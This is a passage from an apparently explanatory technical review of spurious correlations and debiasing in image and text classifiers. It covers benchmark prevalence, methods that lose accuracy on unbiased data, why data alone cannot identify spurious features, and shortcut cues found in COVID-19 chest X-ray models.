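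Comparing with P(y) avoids mistaking class imbalance for bias. If 95% of all the birds in a collection were landbirds, and bird type were unrelated to background, 95% of the birds on land would also be landbirds. The magnitude of the bias would be zero despite the high percentage.

### Real datasets and the benchmarks

At a threshold of 0.1, Kuang and colleagues found a prevalence of 0.08 in COCO and 0.15 in COMPAS, compared with 1 in the existing benchmarks. COCO is a large collection of internet photographs, in which they examined the link between men and skateboards. COMPAS contains scores from a commercial program that rates how likely convicted offenders are to reoffend, and in it they examined the link between race and risk level.

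They also argue that low prevalence should be common, because many cues are rare. Suppose a cue is either present or absent, and its presence raises the share of one label by some amount. Its absence must then lower that share by

drop when absent = rise when present · P(present) / (1 − P(present))

If 8% of images contain a cue, and its presence raises the share of images with a given label by 40 percentage points, its absence lowers that share by only 3.5 points. The other 92% of images are therefore close to neutral. The cue's presence and absence can both be strongly biased only if the cue is about as common as the label it predicts. Benchmark designers arrange this by pairing every class with its own background or colour.

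This argument doesn't apply to attributes that split a dataset more evenly, such as gender. Kuang and colleagues acknowledge that CelebA, a real dataset, resembles the benchmarks when the label is heavy makeup and the cue is gender. For the hair-colour task, the training counts give a magnitude of 0.18 for men and 0.03 for women. The prevalence depends heavily on the threshold, since it is about 0.42 at a threshold of 0.1 and 1 at a threshold of 0.02.

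Two datasets with one pair of attributes each are weak evidence about real data in general. Kuang and colleagues also plotted two tables of personal records, one on income and race and one on credit and age. Neither resembled the benchmarks, but those tables and COMPAS come from fairness research and contain no images. A photograph without a skateboard may still contain another cue. *Common Sense Bias Modeling for Classification Tasks* points out that real datasets often contain many correlated features, so the prevalence for one pair is only a lower limit on the share of examples with any cue.

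*Bias Begins with Data* (2025) reports that the ranking of fairness methods varies considerably between datasets. COCO and COMPAS show that a prevalence of 1 is not universal, but two datasets are too few to show what is typical.

### Debiasing data without a bias

To test the methods on milder biases, Kuang and colleagues made several versions of Coloured MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10. A weak cue appears with its paired class half the time, and a strong cue 98% of the time. The table gives average accuracy on balanced test sets for standard training and for Learning from Failure, which upweights training examples that are hard for a deliberately biased network.

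| Training data | Digits, standard | Digits, Learning from Failure | Photographs, standard | Photographs, Learning from Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 94.14% | 70.19% | 67.91% | 52.04% |
| Ten weak cues | 91.73% | 69.74% | 64.29% | 55.44% |
| One strong cue | 89.82% | 63.35% | 65.05% | 54.15% |
| Ten strong cues | 53.38% | 64.59% | 35.43% | 39.04% |

Learning from Failure beat standard training only in the last row, which shows the usual benchmark design. When the training set had no cue, it scored 24 points lower on the digits and 16 points lower on the photographs. The lower average did not come with better results on counter-examples, where accuracy fell from 85.25% to 57.98% with one strong colour cue.

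Feature swapping and the BiasEnsemble versions of both methods also did worse than standard training on the unbiased sets, by 9 to 19 points.

Suppose the data have either ten strong cues or none. On the digits, Learning from Failure gains 11 points in the first case and loses 24 in the second. By a rough calculation, it therefore raises expected accuracy only if a developer is more than about 68% confident that the bias is strong. For the photographs, the threshold is about 81%.

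Kuang and colleagues describe the data with ten weak cues as low in both magnitude and prevalence, but this doesn't fit their formula well. A colour that appears with its paired digit half the time has a magnitude of 0.37, so at a threshold of 0.1 the prevalence would be 1. They count every image in that set as either aligned or a counter-example. The version with one strong cue is a clearer case of low prevalence, because 90% of its images are neutral if the ten colours are equally common.

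### How neutral examples lose their weight

Earlier work attributed the biased network's low loss on aligned images to the cue being easier to learn than the task. Kuang and colleagues add that the loss is also low because aligned images make up nearly all of a benchmark's training data and so dominate what the network learns.

When most images are neutral, the biased network can't reduce its loss on them by using the cue, so it has to learn the digits. Suppose it gives the true label of a neutral image a probability of 0.95, while the debiased network gives it 0.6. Their losses are 0.05 and 0.51, so the image's weight is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.51), or about 0.09. If the digit is badly written and the biased network gives the true label only 0.1, while the debiased network still gives it 0.6, the biased network's loss is 2.30 and the weight is 0.82.

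The debiased network therefore learns mostly from awkward images and little from clear ones, even though the clear ones show the digit without a misleading colour. Kuang and colleagues tracked the weights on the version with one strong cue and found that the neutral images received little weight.

The accuracy of Learning from Failure generally rose with the number of strongly biased colours, even though this made the data more biased. Its accuracy also improved at first as the colours became stronger cues, then fell when the correlation was extreme.

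### Destroying the target feature

The proposed fix, called Debias in Destruction, changes only the images that the biased network trains on. For object recognition, Kuang and colleagues cut each image into patches and shuffle them. This breaks up the object's shape but keeps colour and many kinds of image corruption. The debiased network still trains on the original images.

Once its shape is removed, a neutral digit gives the biased network almost no information it can use to classify the image. If the network spreads its probability evenly over ten classes, the loss is 2.30, and the image in the example above gets a weight of 0.82 instead of 0.09. An image with a strong colour cue remains easy to classify, so its weight stays low.

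The table shows accuracy after training on the unbiased sets, where standard training scored 94.14% and 67.91%.

| Method | Digits, original | Digits, repaired | Photographs, original | Photographs, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from Failure | 70.19% | 93.18% | 52.04% | 57.29% |
| Feature swapping | 75.24% | 92.24% | 58.50% | 64.58% |
| BiasEnsemble with Learning from Failure | 84.14% | 90.02% | 55.64% | 56.28% |
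| BiasEnsemble with feature swapping | 80.66% | 89.10% | 58.57% | 62.97% |

On the digits, the repair removed most of the damage and also helped where a bias existed. With one strong colour cue, repaired Learning from Failure scored 90.54% on counter-examples, about five points above standard training, with almost the same average accuracy. With ten strong cues, the repair raised its average accuracy from 64.59% to 68.00%. By the same rough calculation as before, the repaired method would be worth using on the digits if the probability of strong bias were above about 6%.

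Results on the photographs were much weaker. None of the four repaired methods reached the average accuracy of standard training on any version except the one with ten strong cues. For repaired Learning from Failure, the break-even probability is still about 63%. Kuang and colleagues attribute the difference to the texture and colour that remain in the shuffled patches, which help to identify an object, whereas only shape identifies a digit.

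The gain on photographs also depended on the patch size. On the version with one strong cue, patches of 8 pixels raised the accuracy of Learning from Failure from 54.15% to 63.06%, while patches of 2, 4 and 16 pixels gave between 53.69% and 55.40%. Covering the centre of the image with a 32-pixel square gave 55.76%, but the original photographs are only 32 pixels wide, so the square presumably hid everything. A network given a blank image can't detect a bias, so the small gains at the other settings may come only from keeping the first network from learning the objects.

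Just Train Twice can use the same repair in its first training run. The table gives worst-group accuracy on three real datasets.

| Dataset | Standard training | Just Train Twice | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 76.4% | 73.0% | 75.7% |
| CivilComments | 50.9% | 59.5% | 65.9% |
| CelebA | 45.6% | 73.1% | 81.6% |

On MultiNLI, even the repaired version stayed slightly below standard training.

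Kuang and colleagues say that the repair needs no information about the bias, because developers usually know what they want a model to recognise. But it needs a transformation that destroys the target and keeps the cue, and each task needs a different one. For the two text datasets, they shuffle the words, which disrupts the meaning of a sentence but keeps cues such as "not". For CelebA, they convert the images to greyscale because the label is hair colour, though blond hair probably still looks lighter than dark hair.

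The same transformation can remove the cue. In the CIFAR-10 variant where the position of a red patch gave the class, shuffling would have moved the patch at random, so the biased network could not have learned the cue. Someone who knows nothing about the bias can't rule out that the transformation will remove it.

### Smaller losses in other tests

Zhao and colleagues also ran Learning from Failure on Coloured MNIST with no correlation between colour and digit. Standard training scored 97.8%, Learning from Failure 95.1%, and their own method, which combines gradient alignment with a search for counter-examples, 96.8%. The 2.7-point drop with Learning from Failure is about a ninth of the drop Kuang and colleagues measured.

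Both experiments used a network with three hidden layers, but their training schedules differ. The choice of checkpoint may also explain part of the gap. In their main comparison, Zhao and colleagues report each method's best epoch, as earlier studies did, and they list the last epoch separately. With 95% of the digits aligned, Learning from Failure dropped from 88.2% at its best epoch to 78.0% at its last, while standard training dropped only from 85.7% to 85.3%. If the unbiased test also used the best epoch, its result understates how much accuracy a developer would lose without a balanced test set for choosing the epoch.

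The benefit is just as sensitive to this choice. With 98% of the digits aligned, Learning from Failure beat standard training by 13.1 points at the best epoch but by only 1.6 at the last. Given a loss of 2.7 points on unbiased data, the method would be worth using if the probability of strong bias were above 17% based on the best-epoch gain, or above 63% based on the last-epoch gain.

Zhao and colleagues attribute their method's small drop in performance to its tendency to treat hard images as counter-examples when there are no real ones. Gradient alignment limits this drop by reserving a share of the total contribution to the updates for images that the method classes as aligned. That share is about 38% at the setting they use for the digits, whereas Learning from Failure sets no minimum.

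*Model Debiasing by Learnable Data Augmentation* (2024) reports a gain instead of a loss. It applied two augmentation methods to the standard CIFAR-10 photographs, with no added cue, and both beat standard training. Augmentation often improves accuracy on ordinary data, so the gain may have little to do with debiasing. Still, adding varied examples seems less risky on unbiased data than reducing the weight of easy ones.

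Most of the more recent comparisons use biased data, so they are indirect evidence. *Selective Mixup for Debiasing Question Selection in Computerized Adaptive Testing* (2025) studies programs that choose the next question for a student. Its method and plain reweighting helped when the test data differed from the training data, but slightly reduced accuracy when the two matched. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) tests debiasing methods on UrbanCars, a deliberately biased benchmark of car images, using fixed features from CLIP, a pretrained image-and-text model. Most of the methods had lower worst-group accuracy than a plain linear classifier on the same features, so debiasing does not always help even when the data is strongly biased.

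## Why the data alone cannot show which feature is spurious

*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves that inputs and labels alone can't show which features of a training set are spurious, however many examples it contains. Debiasing would be safer if a developer could find this out by inspecting the data.

### Two worlds with the same data

Their example has a label Y and two features, X₁ and X₂, each of which is 0 or 1. The data come in equal parts from two environments. An environment is a set of examples collected under the same conditions, such as photographs from one nature reserve. A stable feature directly causes the label and has the same relation to it in every environment, while a spurious feature's relation to the label can change between environments.

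In world A, X₁ is stable and matches the label in 75% of examples in both environments, while X₂ matches it in 80% of examples in the first environment and 90% in the second. In world B, X₂ is stable and matches the label in 85% of examples in both environments, while X₁ matches it in 80% of examples in the first and 70% in the second.

In each environment, the two features are independent given the label, so their probabilities of matching it multiply. In the first environment of world A, for example, both match the label with probability 0.75 · 0.80 = 0.60.

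| Features that match the label | A, first | A, second | A, pooled | B, first | B, second | B, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.600 | 0.675 | 0.6375 | 0.680 | 0.595 | 0.6375 |
| Only X₁ | 0.150 | 0.075 | 0.1125 | 0.120 | 0.105 | 0.1125 |
| Only X₂ | 0.200 | 0.225 | 0.2125 | 0.170 | 0.255 | 0.2125 |
| Neither | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.0375 | 0.030 | 0.045 | 0.0375 |

The environments differ, but the pooled columns are identical. The two labels are equally common, so these four numbers describe the pooled data completely.

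An algorithm that receives only the pooled data gets the same input in both worlds, so it must produce the same classifier in both (or, if it makes random choices, each classifier with the same probability). Suppose the spurious feature matches the label in only 10% of test examples. A classifier that uses X₁ then scores 75% in world A and 10% in world B, and one that uses X₂ scores 10% in world A and 85% in world B. A classifier that combines the two features, following them when they agree and guessing when they disagree, scores below chance in both worlds (42.5% in A and 47.5% in B). More data would only give better estimates of the same four probabilities.

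Lin and colleagues prove that a similar exchange is possible for any dataset in which a spurious feature is related to the label. For Waterbirds, the chain rule of probability gives

P(bird, background, label) = P · P(label | background) · P(bird | background, label)

An imaginary process could therefore pick a background, sample a label that depends only on the background, and then sample a bird that depends on both. The resulting dataset would have the same distribution as Waterbirds, but the background would cause the label and the bird would be spurious. People reject this account because they know what "waterbird" means, which the images and labels cannot establish. A tool that searches for candidate biases could list both features, but the data wouldn't show which one to distrust. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) describes a related problem in choosing which unlabelled images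 to annotate, because stable and spurious features are equally useful for modelling the input.

### Exchanging shape and colour

Lin and colleagues tested the argument on a two-class version of Coloured MNIST with noisy labels. In the original version, which follows world A, the digit's shape is stable and its colour is spurious. They built a second version that follows world B, where colour is stable and shape is spurious.

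One method in the test, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), received the environment of every training image. It looks for features on which a single classifier is optimal in all environments. In world A, the optimal confidence for a classifier that uses colour is 80% in the first environment and 90% in the second, so no single colour classifier is optimal in both. For a classifier that uses shape, the optimal confidence is 75% in both.

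Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, try to do without environment labels by inferring them.

1. Train a reference model in the standard way and freeze it.
2. Split the training examples into two groups, so that the relation between the model's output and the label differs as much as possible between them.
3. Treat the groups as environments and train a method such as IRM or Group DRO on them.

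If the reference model uses only the spurious feature, the most extreme split puts the bias-aligned examples in one group and the counter-examples in the other. On Waterbirds, the procedure raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%, compared with 84.6% for Group DRO, which used the true group labels.

The table gives test accuracy on the two versions of the digits.

| Method | Shape stable, colour spurious | Colour stable, shape spurious |
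|---|---|---|
| Standard training on the stable feature alone | 72.1% | 85.0% |
| Standard training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| Environment inference | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM with environment labels | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Learning from Failure, which upweights images that are hard for a biased network to classify, still relied mainly on colour in both versions. Environment inference discarded colour in both, which was correct in the first version but not in the second. Only IRM did well in both.

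Training accuracy was also nearly the same in both versions for standard training (86.4% and 86.3%) and Learning from Failure (76.7% and 76.6%), as expected if the two training sets look alike. For IRM it differed (71.4% and 84.9%) because the environment labels led it to rely on a different feature in each version.

Creager and colleagues had already found that their method depends on what the reference model learns. They varied the share of flipped labels in the original version, where colour matches the label in about 85% of training images. With more than 20% of labels flipped, the reference model learned colour, and environment inference did at least as well as IRM. With fewer than 10% flipped, shape predicted the label better than colour, and the reference model learned shape. Environment inference then failed, although standard training did well. A reference model programmed to use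 colour worked at every noise level, but building one requires knowing in advance that colour is the spurious cue.

### Extra information about the environments

To break the symmetry, Lin and colleagues use an additional variable Z recorded with each example, such as the time or place of a photograph. Their method learns to divide the examples into environments using Z alone. It adds this penalty to the ordinary loss:

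penalty = λ · Σ over environments k of (loss of the shared classifier in k − loss of the best separate classifier for k)

Training divides the data into environments to maximize the penalty and selects features to minimize the total loss. A feature is penalized if its relation to the label changes between environments, because a separate classifier for each environment would do better than a shared one.

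The method needs Z to meet two conditions. Let H(Y | X) be the uncertainty about the label that remains once X is known.

- For every division based on Z, H(Y | stable features, environment) = H(Y | stable features).
- For each spurious feature, some division makes H(Y | spurious feature, environment) clearly smaller than H(Y | spurious feature).

Knowing the environment must not help predict the label from the stable features, but it must help predict the label from each spurious feature. Both conditions hold in world A if Z is the true environment. Knowing Z leaves the uncertainty about the label given X₁ unchanged, but lowers the uncertainty given X₂ from 0.423 to 0.413.

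Under some further assumptions, such as a sufficiently flexible classifier, Lin and colleagues prove that these conditions are enough for their method to find the stable features. They also prove that the method fails if either condition is not met. The guarantees cover selecting features from a list and learning linear combinations of them, but not the features of a deep network.

The first condition fails if Z reveals the label. It also fails if a method can assign each training example to an environment individually, as environment inference does, because the assignment can then encode the label. The second condition fails if Z is unrelated to the changes in the cue. In one simulation, the cue's reliability varied along one coordinate of each example's location but not the other. Accuracy in the worst test environment was 77.2% when Z was the relevant coordinate and 16.8% when it was the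 other.

On a CelebA task where the label is smiling and the cue is gender, they used seven other annotations as Z, including youth and eyeglasses. Accuracy in the worst test environment rose from 47.6% with standard training to 67.3%. IRM with environments based on gender reached 75.0%. One of the seven annotations was high cheekbones. Smiling may make the cheekbones look higher, so this choice may not meet the first condition.

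Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, extend the impossibility result to graphs, such as diagrams of molecules. They object that suitable extra variables are often unavailable and that nobody can verify the two conditions without further assumptions. They assume instead that whichever is the stronger predictor, the stable features or the spurious ones, is stronger in every environment, and say that this assumption resolves the counter-example.

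The assumption rules out exact ties, but it doesn't distinguish world A from world B. X₂ is the stronger predictor in every environment of both worlds, so somebody must still know whether the stronger feature is the spurious one. Chen and colleagues rely for this on an assistant model that has to be sensitive to changes in the environment.

A few labelled examples from the setting where people will use the model would also help. Suppose again that the spurious feature matches the label in 10% of test examples. Where the two features disagree, the label matches the stable feature about 96% of the time in world A and 98% in world B. One label from such an example would usually be enough to tell which world we are in. DivDis, which trains two classifiers to disagree, uses target labels in the same way to choose between them.

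### How many environments are enough

Two environments can be enough for one spurious feature, but more spurious features generally require more environments. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition under which several environments are enough to identify the stable features. Informally, the environments must differ in enough independent ways to expose every spurious feature and every combination of them.

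Suppose photographs from two nature reserves have two spurious features, background and lighting. In the first reserve, background follows the label with strength 0.9 and lighting with strength 0.5. In the second, the strengths are 0.7 and 0.3. Both strengths change between the reserves, but background minus lighting is 0.4 in each, so the combination looks stable. A third reserve with strengths of 0.9 and 0.3 would show that it isn't, because the difference there is 0.6.

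In symbols, let each example have d dimensions, of which k are stable and d − k are spurious. In environment e, the spurious part equals μ_e · Y plus noise, where μ_e lists the strengths of the d − k spurious features. The differences between environments form the matrix

F = Σ over pairs e < e′ of (μ_e − μ_e′)(μ_e − μ_e′)ᵀ

Apart from exceptional coincidences, the stable features are identifiable if

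rank(F) = d − k

The rank counts the independent directions in which the environments differ. It can't exceed the number of environments minus one, so the condition requires at least d − k + 1 environments. The first two reserves give a rank of 1, and the third raises it to 2. If μ_e is the same everywhere, no amount of data identifies the stable features. When the environments differ only slightly, the number of examples needed grows with the inverse square of the difference, so halving the difference quadruples the number of examples.

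The rank condition is sufficient but not necessary. By default, Zhou and colleagues simulated 20 features, four of them stable, in four environments, although the condition would require 17. Accuracy in picking the stable features still rose from 20% to 100% as the environments became more different. This task was easier because the algorithm chose among individual features, not all their combinations.

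The proof assumes linear relations and Gaussian noise. Stable features can also be hard to find even when they are identifiable in principle. In the simulations, the best efficient method needed up to 27 times as many examples as trying every subset of features, but the time needed to try every subset grows exponentially with the number of features.

### Simplicity as the missing information

Learning from Failure and similar methods have no environment labels, so they need another basis for treating one feature rather than another as spurious. They usually assume that networks learn simple cues first. Lin and colleagues think such assumptions explain why these methods work on their benchmarks, and ask researchers to state the assumptions explicitly. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) explicitly states a "strong spurious assumption", which is that a model becomes biased only when the spurious features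 are stronger than the right ones.

Waterbirds fits this assumption. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* separated birds from backgrounds, tracked a network's output for each during training, and found that the output for the background settled much sooner. The paper also proves that, when the cue is strong and common enough, there is an early period in which expected loss is below log 2 (the loss of a random guess between two classes) for every aligned example and above it for every counter-example. The loss is therefore a good guide to the counter-examples during that period.

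The cue has to be simpler than the right feature, as well as common. Qiu and colleagues studied features that depend on whether an even or odd number of inputs is negative, and found that the initial push towards such a feature shrinks quickly as the number of inputs it involves grows. If the cue and the right feature are equally complex, the right one has a small head start even when 95% of examples are aligned.

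These results do not mean that a simple feature is likely to be spurious, as the second version of the digits shows. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* trained a ResNet-18 on images of a circle and a square whose colours both predicted the label. The network relied too heavily on the larger shape, even when that shape was the poorer predictor. A bird that fills most of a picture may therefore be easier to learn than the background. Standard training would probably do well on such pictures, but a method that suppresses whatever a network learns first would suppress the bird.

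A spurious feature can also be slow to learn. Lim and colleagues made a version of Waterbirds with smaller birds and two spurious cues. A network without pretraining learned one cue faster than the type of bird and the other more slowly. A search based on learning speed would have found only the cue learned faster.

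## Searching for an unnamed bias: chest X-rays and image benchmarks

During the COVID-19 pandemic, dozens of studies presented classifiers that seemed to detect the disease accurately on chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that such classifiers relied on features that revealed where an image came from, such as text markers and the patient's position. Unlike the cues deliberately built into Waterbirds and Coloured MNIST, these features were there by accident, and ordinary test sets did not reveal them.

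### Recognising the source of an X-ray

In 2020, researchers had few X-rays of COVID-19 patients and often took positive and negative images from different collections. In the extreme case, which Janizek calls "worst-case confounding" (Allen School, 2021), every positive image comes from one collection and every negative image from another. A network can then get every training label right by recognising which collection an image came from. The data contain no counter-examples, and Janizek says that techniques for weaker associations don't work here.

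DeGrave and colleagues built their training set the way the published studies had. They tested their networks on held-out images from that set and on a second dataset that represented new hospitals. According to the Allen School, performance stayed high on the held-out images, but accuracy fell by half on the second dataset. The researchers then trained networks on the second dataset, which seemed less prone to the problem because its images came from a single region. Performance on outside data dropped in the same way.

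A single network might have picked up an odd cue by chance. To rule this out, DeGrave and colleagues made small changes to one representative design and audited hundreds of models, according to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*.

They looked for the cues with saliency maps and a generative adversarial network. A saliency map colours each part of an image by how much it affects the prediction. A generative adversarial network can learn to alter an X-ray until it resembles one from the other class, and the alterations show what separates the classes. The saliency maps often highlighted the image corners, the diaphragm and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, sometimes instead of the lungs. Janizek warns that a model may appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays and that its problems become clear only over many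 images.

Other COVID-19 datasets had a similar weakness. *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021) used 655 X-rays of COVID-19 patients and 1,069 X-rays, taken before COVID-19 emerged, of patients with other kinds of pneumonia. A model could have used any change in equipment or practice between the two periods as a cue.

### Why held-out images hide the cue

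If all positive images come from hospital A and all negative ones from hospital B, a random split puts the same cue in the training and test sets, so a classifier that recognises the hospital scores 100% on both.

Even an imperfect link between hospital and diagnosis can mislead a network. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai, a New York hospital, to detect pneumonia. *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018) reports the results as AUC, the probability that a random image with pneumonia gets a higher score than a random image without it (0.5 is chance).

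| Training images | Test images from the same source | Test images from other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 (Mount Sinai), 0.725 (Indiana) |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 (NIH), 0.756 (Indiana) |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 (Indiana) |

The network trained on both sources scored higher on the pooled test images than on either hospital's images alone (0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH). Pooling therefore seemed to help a great deal, but the pooled score was higher because pneumonia was much more common at one hospital. A trivial model that ranked images only by their hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861 on the pooled images.

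A short calculation shows how. Let a be the share of pneumonia images that come from the hospital with more pneumonia, and b the share of the other images that do. If ties count as half, ranking by hospital gives

AUC = a(1 − b) + ½ · [ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)] = ½ + (a − b)/2

An AUC of 0.861 therefore means that a exceeds b by about 72 percentage points. Scoring each hospital separately removes this advantage, but a developer has to know which hospital each image came from and think to split the test set by hospital.

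A cue can also come from treatment, within a single hospital. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, a tube that is visible on later X-rays. In *Hidden stratification causes clinically meaningful failures in machine learning for medical imaging* (2020), Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues found that a classifier recognised collapsed lungs much better when a drain was present. Its overall score did not show how much worse it performed on untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

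### What an outside test can show

Testing on another hospital's images is the most direct way to expose such cues, but a lower score doesn't show what caused the drop. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) trained several networks on each of four large public collections and tested them on the others. The best networks trained on PadChest and CheXpert had AUCs of 0.944 and 0.848, respectively, on held-out images from their own collections. Scores fell significantly on the other collections. The area under the precision-recall curve fell more than the AUC did, by up to 0.411 for networks trained on CheXpert.

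Precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, depends on how common a disease is. Suppose a classifier detects 80% of ill patients and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones. If 30% of 1,000 patients are ill, it flags 240 of them and 70 healthy patients, a precision of 77%. If only 5% are ill, it flags 40 of them and 95 healthy patients, and precision falls to 30%, even though the classifier is just as good at telling ill patients from healthy ones. Part of a drop in the precision-recall score may therefore come from the disease being rarer rather than from a spurious cue.

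An outside test also misses any cue that the two datasets share. If most patients with collapsed lungs at both hospitals have drains, a classifier that detects drains will do well at both.

### Explanations and unsuspected cues

Saliency maps can reveal a problem without an outside test, at least when someone knows what a normal map should look like. In *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021), clinicians reviewed 500 maps for COVID-19 classifiers. The maps tended to highlight bones and soft tissue instead of the widespread cloudiness in both lungs typical of the disease. In one case, the classifier correctly diagnosed COVID-19 with a probability of 94%, so its answer alone would not have raised suspicion.

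In *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted cues in image datasets and trained models that verifiably relied on them. They then tested three types of explanation: maps of the pixels most important to a prediction, scores for how much a model uses a named concept, and rankings of the training images that most influenced a prediction. None was effective when the user didn't know which cue to look for. The explanations did worst on cues that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. The pixel maps also sometimes suggested that a model relied on a cue when it didn't.

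The design of these tools helps explain the results. A concept score applies only to a concept the user has already supplied, so it can't reveal a new one. A pixel map shows where a cue is but not what it is. If the map highlights the background, the cue could be its colour, its contents or its sharpness. In the X-ray studies, the highlighted regions stood out because doctors know COVID-19 appears in the lungs. A map that highlights the lungs would look reassuring even if the model were responding to image contrast there.

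The maps also need checking. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) includes a test that replaces the trained final layer with random values and compares the maps before and after. A map that hardly changes gives little information about what that layer learned.

Another approach is to build a detector for one suspected cue. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* trains networks to detect the contrast or sharpness of COVID-19 X-rays and makes each one pass two tests before using it on real datasets. One set of detectors had AUCs between 0.49 and 0.56 on ordinary images, where they should find nothing, and separated the classes perfectly on images altered to contain the cue. These detectors can find a cue that is almost invisible to people, but someone has to suspect contrast or sharpness first.

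### Gradient probes

Some methods from 2026 also try to suggest which cue might be biasing a model. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) looks for this cue in a trained model's mistakes. The method needs the model's internal activations and a set of held-out images with class labels, but no labels for the cue. For each class, it works as follows.

1. Cut the images that the model assigns to the class into patches, and record the model's internal activations for each patch.
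2. Find a small number of "concepts", usually eight or ten, such that adding non-negative amounts of them approximately reproduces every patch's activations.
3. For each misclassified image, move the activations one step in the direction that reduces the loss. The model's parameters stay the same.
4. Record which concepts this step switches on or off.

The mistakes fall into two kinds. For the class "landbird", a false negative is a landbird that the model calls a waterbird, and a false positive is a waterbird that it calls a landbird. A landbird over water already has a landbird's body, so the step that corrects the mistake should mainly add forest. A waterbird in a forest has no landbird body to remove, so the correcting step should remove forest. The bias score of a concept is

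score = ½ · (share of false negatives where the step adds it + share of false positives where the step removes it)

with any changes in the opposite direction subtracted. If the step adds "vegetation" to 70% of the false negatives and removes it from 60% of the false positives, its score is 0.65. Vitry and colleagues flag concepts that score above 0.55.

On Waterbirds, the flagged concepts matched the background well. An image-labelling program described typical patches with words such as "bamboo" for landbirds and "wave" for waterbirds. Flagged concepts had an average correlation of 0.39 with the background, compared with 0.15 for other concepts. On CelebA, the corresponding correlations with gender were only 0.16 and 0.12. The flagged concepts there included hair, lips and eye make-up, probably because no single patch of a face contains everything that indicates gender.

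Vitry and colleagues then removed the flagged concepts from the model's activations at test time, without retraining. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Concepts removed | Waterbirds | CelebA | Coloured MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9% | 43.4% | 31.2% |
| Flagged concepts | 63.8% | 53.8% | 23.0% |
| The same number of random concepts | 43.7% | 45.4% | 11.1% |

On the digits, the method found colour, but removing it did harm, perhaps because the same concepts also contained information about shape. The digit 9 was usually grey, but the method flagged no concept for it in any of ten runs.

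The method also gives false alarms. In a network trained on digits with random colours, it flagged one or two concepts on average. Removing them lowered worst-group accuracy from 88.3% to between 75% and 82%, another case of debiasing doing harm where there was no bias. A threshold of 0.7 would have avoided these false alarms, but Vitry and colleagues chose 0.55 by comparing scores with the known cues, which a user can't do when the bias is unknown.

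The method also works best on a model that makes many mistakes, and the held-out images must include the cue. A person still has to judge the result. For example, one of the concepts it flagged for blond people was hair, which is what the model should use to identify them. As the two worlds with identical data showed, the images and labels alone are not enough to determine whether such a feature is spurious.

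### Comparing captions

Concepts expressed in words are easier to judge. Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, audit models that search for images matching a text query. Their method needs a collection of images, a query, a captioning model and a language model, but no labels. The captioning model describes every image, and the language model turns each description into a list of items, such as "smiling" or "white shirt". For each item e, the method computes

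shift(e) = share of the top k search results with e − share of all images with e

In one test, Parent and colleagues turned a random half of a set of television photographs grey and searched for "expensive". None of the top 20 results was grey, so the shift was 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. If colour had not affected the search, the chance of this would have been about one in a million. The method ranked "black-and-white" as the strongest association, although nobody had specified colour as something to look for.

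Captions contain errors, but these needn't reverse the result. Suppose the captioning model mentions an item in a share α of the images that contain it and a share β of those that don't. On average, the measured shift is then

measured shift = (α − β) · true shift

With α = 0.7 and β = 0.1, a true shift of −0.5 appears as −0.3. The formula assumes that the error rates are the same among the top results as elsewhere. An item that the captioning model never mentions has α = β = 0, so the method can't find it. Image sharpness might be one, since captions rarely describe it.

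Parent and colleagues also prove a guarantee for finite samples. With probability 1 − δ, the measured shift differs from the value in this formula by at most

√[ ½ · (1/k + 1/n) · log(4/δ) ]

where n is the number of images. For 100 search results, 2,000 images and δ = 0.05, this is about 0.15. Many of the shifts they report are between 0.05 and 0.10, so they rely on resampling the data instead of the guarantee to decide which are significant.

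Their main result is an average AUC of 0.93 over six queries, which measures how well 16 of the discovered items predict whether an image will be among the top 5% of results. This is evidence that the items are related to the model's ranking, but it doesn't measure the share of biases found. Their test on Waterbirds provides even weaker evidence. The method listed frequent items such as "water" and "trees", which shows that the captions mention backgrounds, but not that the method discovered the link between background and type of bird.

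The associations seem to come from the model and not just from one collection of faces. Of 15 shifts found on one set of faces and measurable on another, 14 had the same direction in both. Parent and colleagues point out that the method doesn't assess whether an association is harmful or relevant, and can't replace human judgement in high-stakes uses.

### Splitting each class in several ways

CHORD, a method from Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*, looks for the affected examples without naming the cue. It extends the method in *Let Samples Speak*, which compares each example's features with the average features of every class. For an example x, let

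d(x) = squared distance to its own class average − squared distance to the nearest other class average

If an image of a waterbird in a forest has a squared distance of 9 to the waterbird average and 6 to the landbird average, d is 9 − 6 = 3. Because d is positive, the image is a likely counter-example.

*Let Samples Speak* proves when this works in a simple model with two classes. Let B be the strength of the cue relative to the right feature, and ρ the share of aligned examples. The sign of d separates aligned examples from counter-examples exactly if

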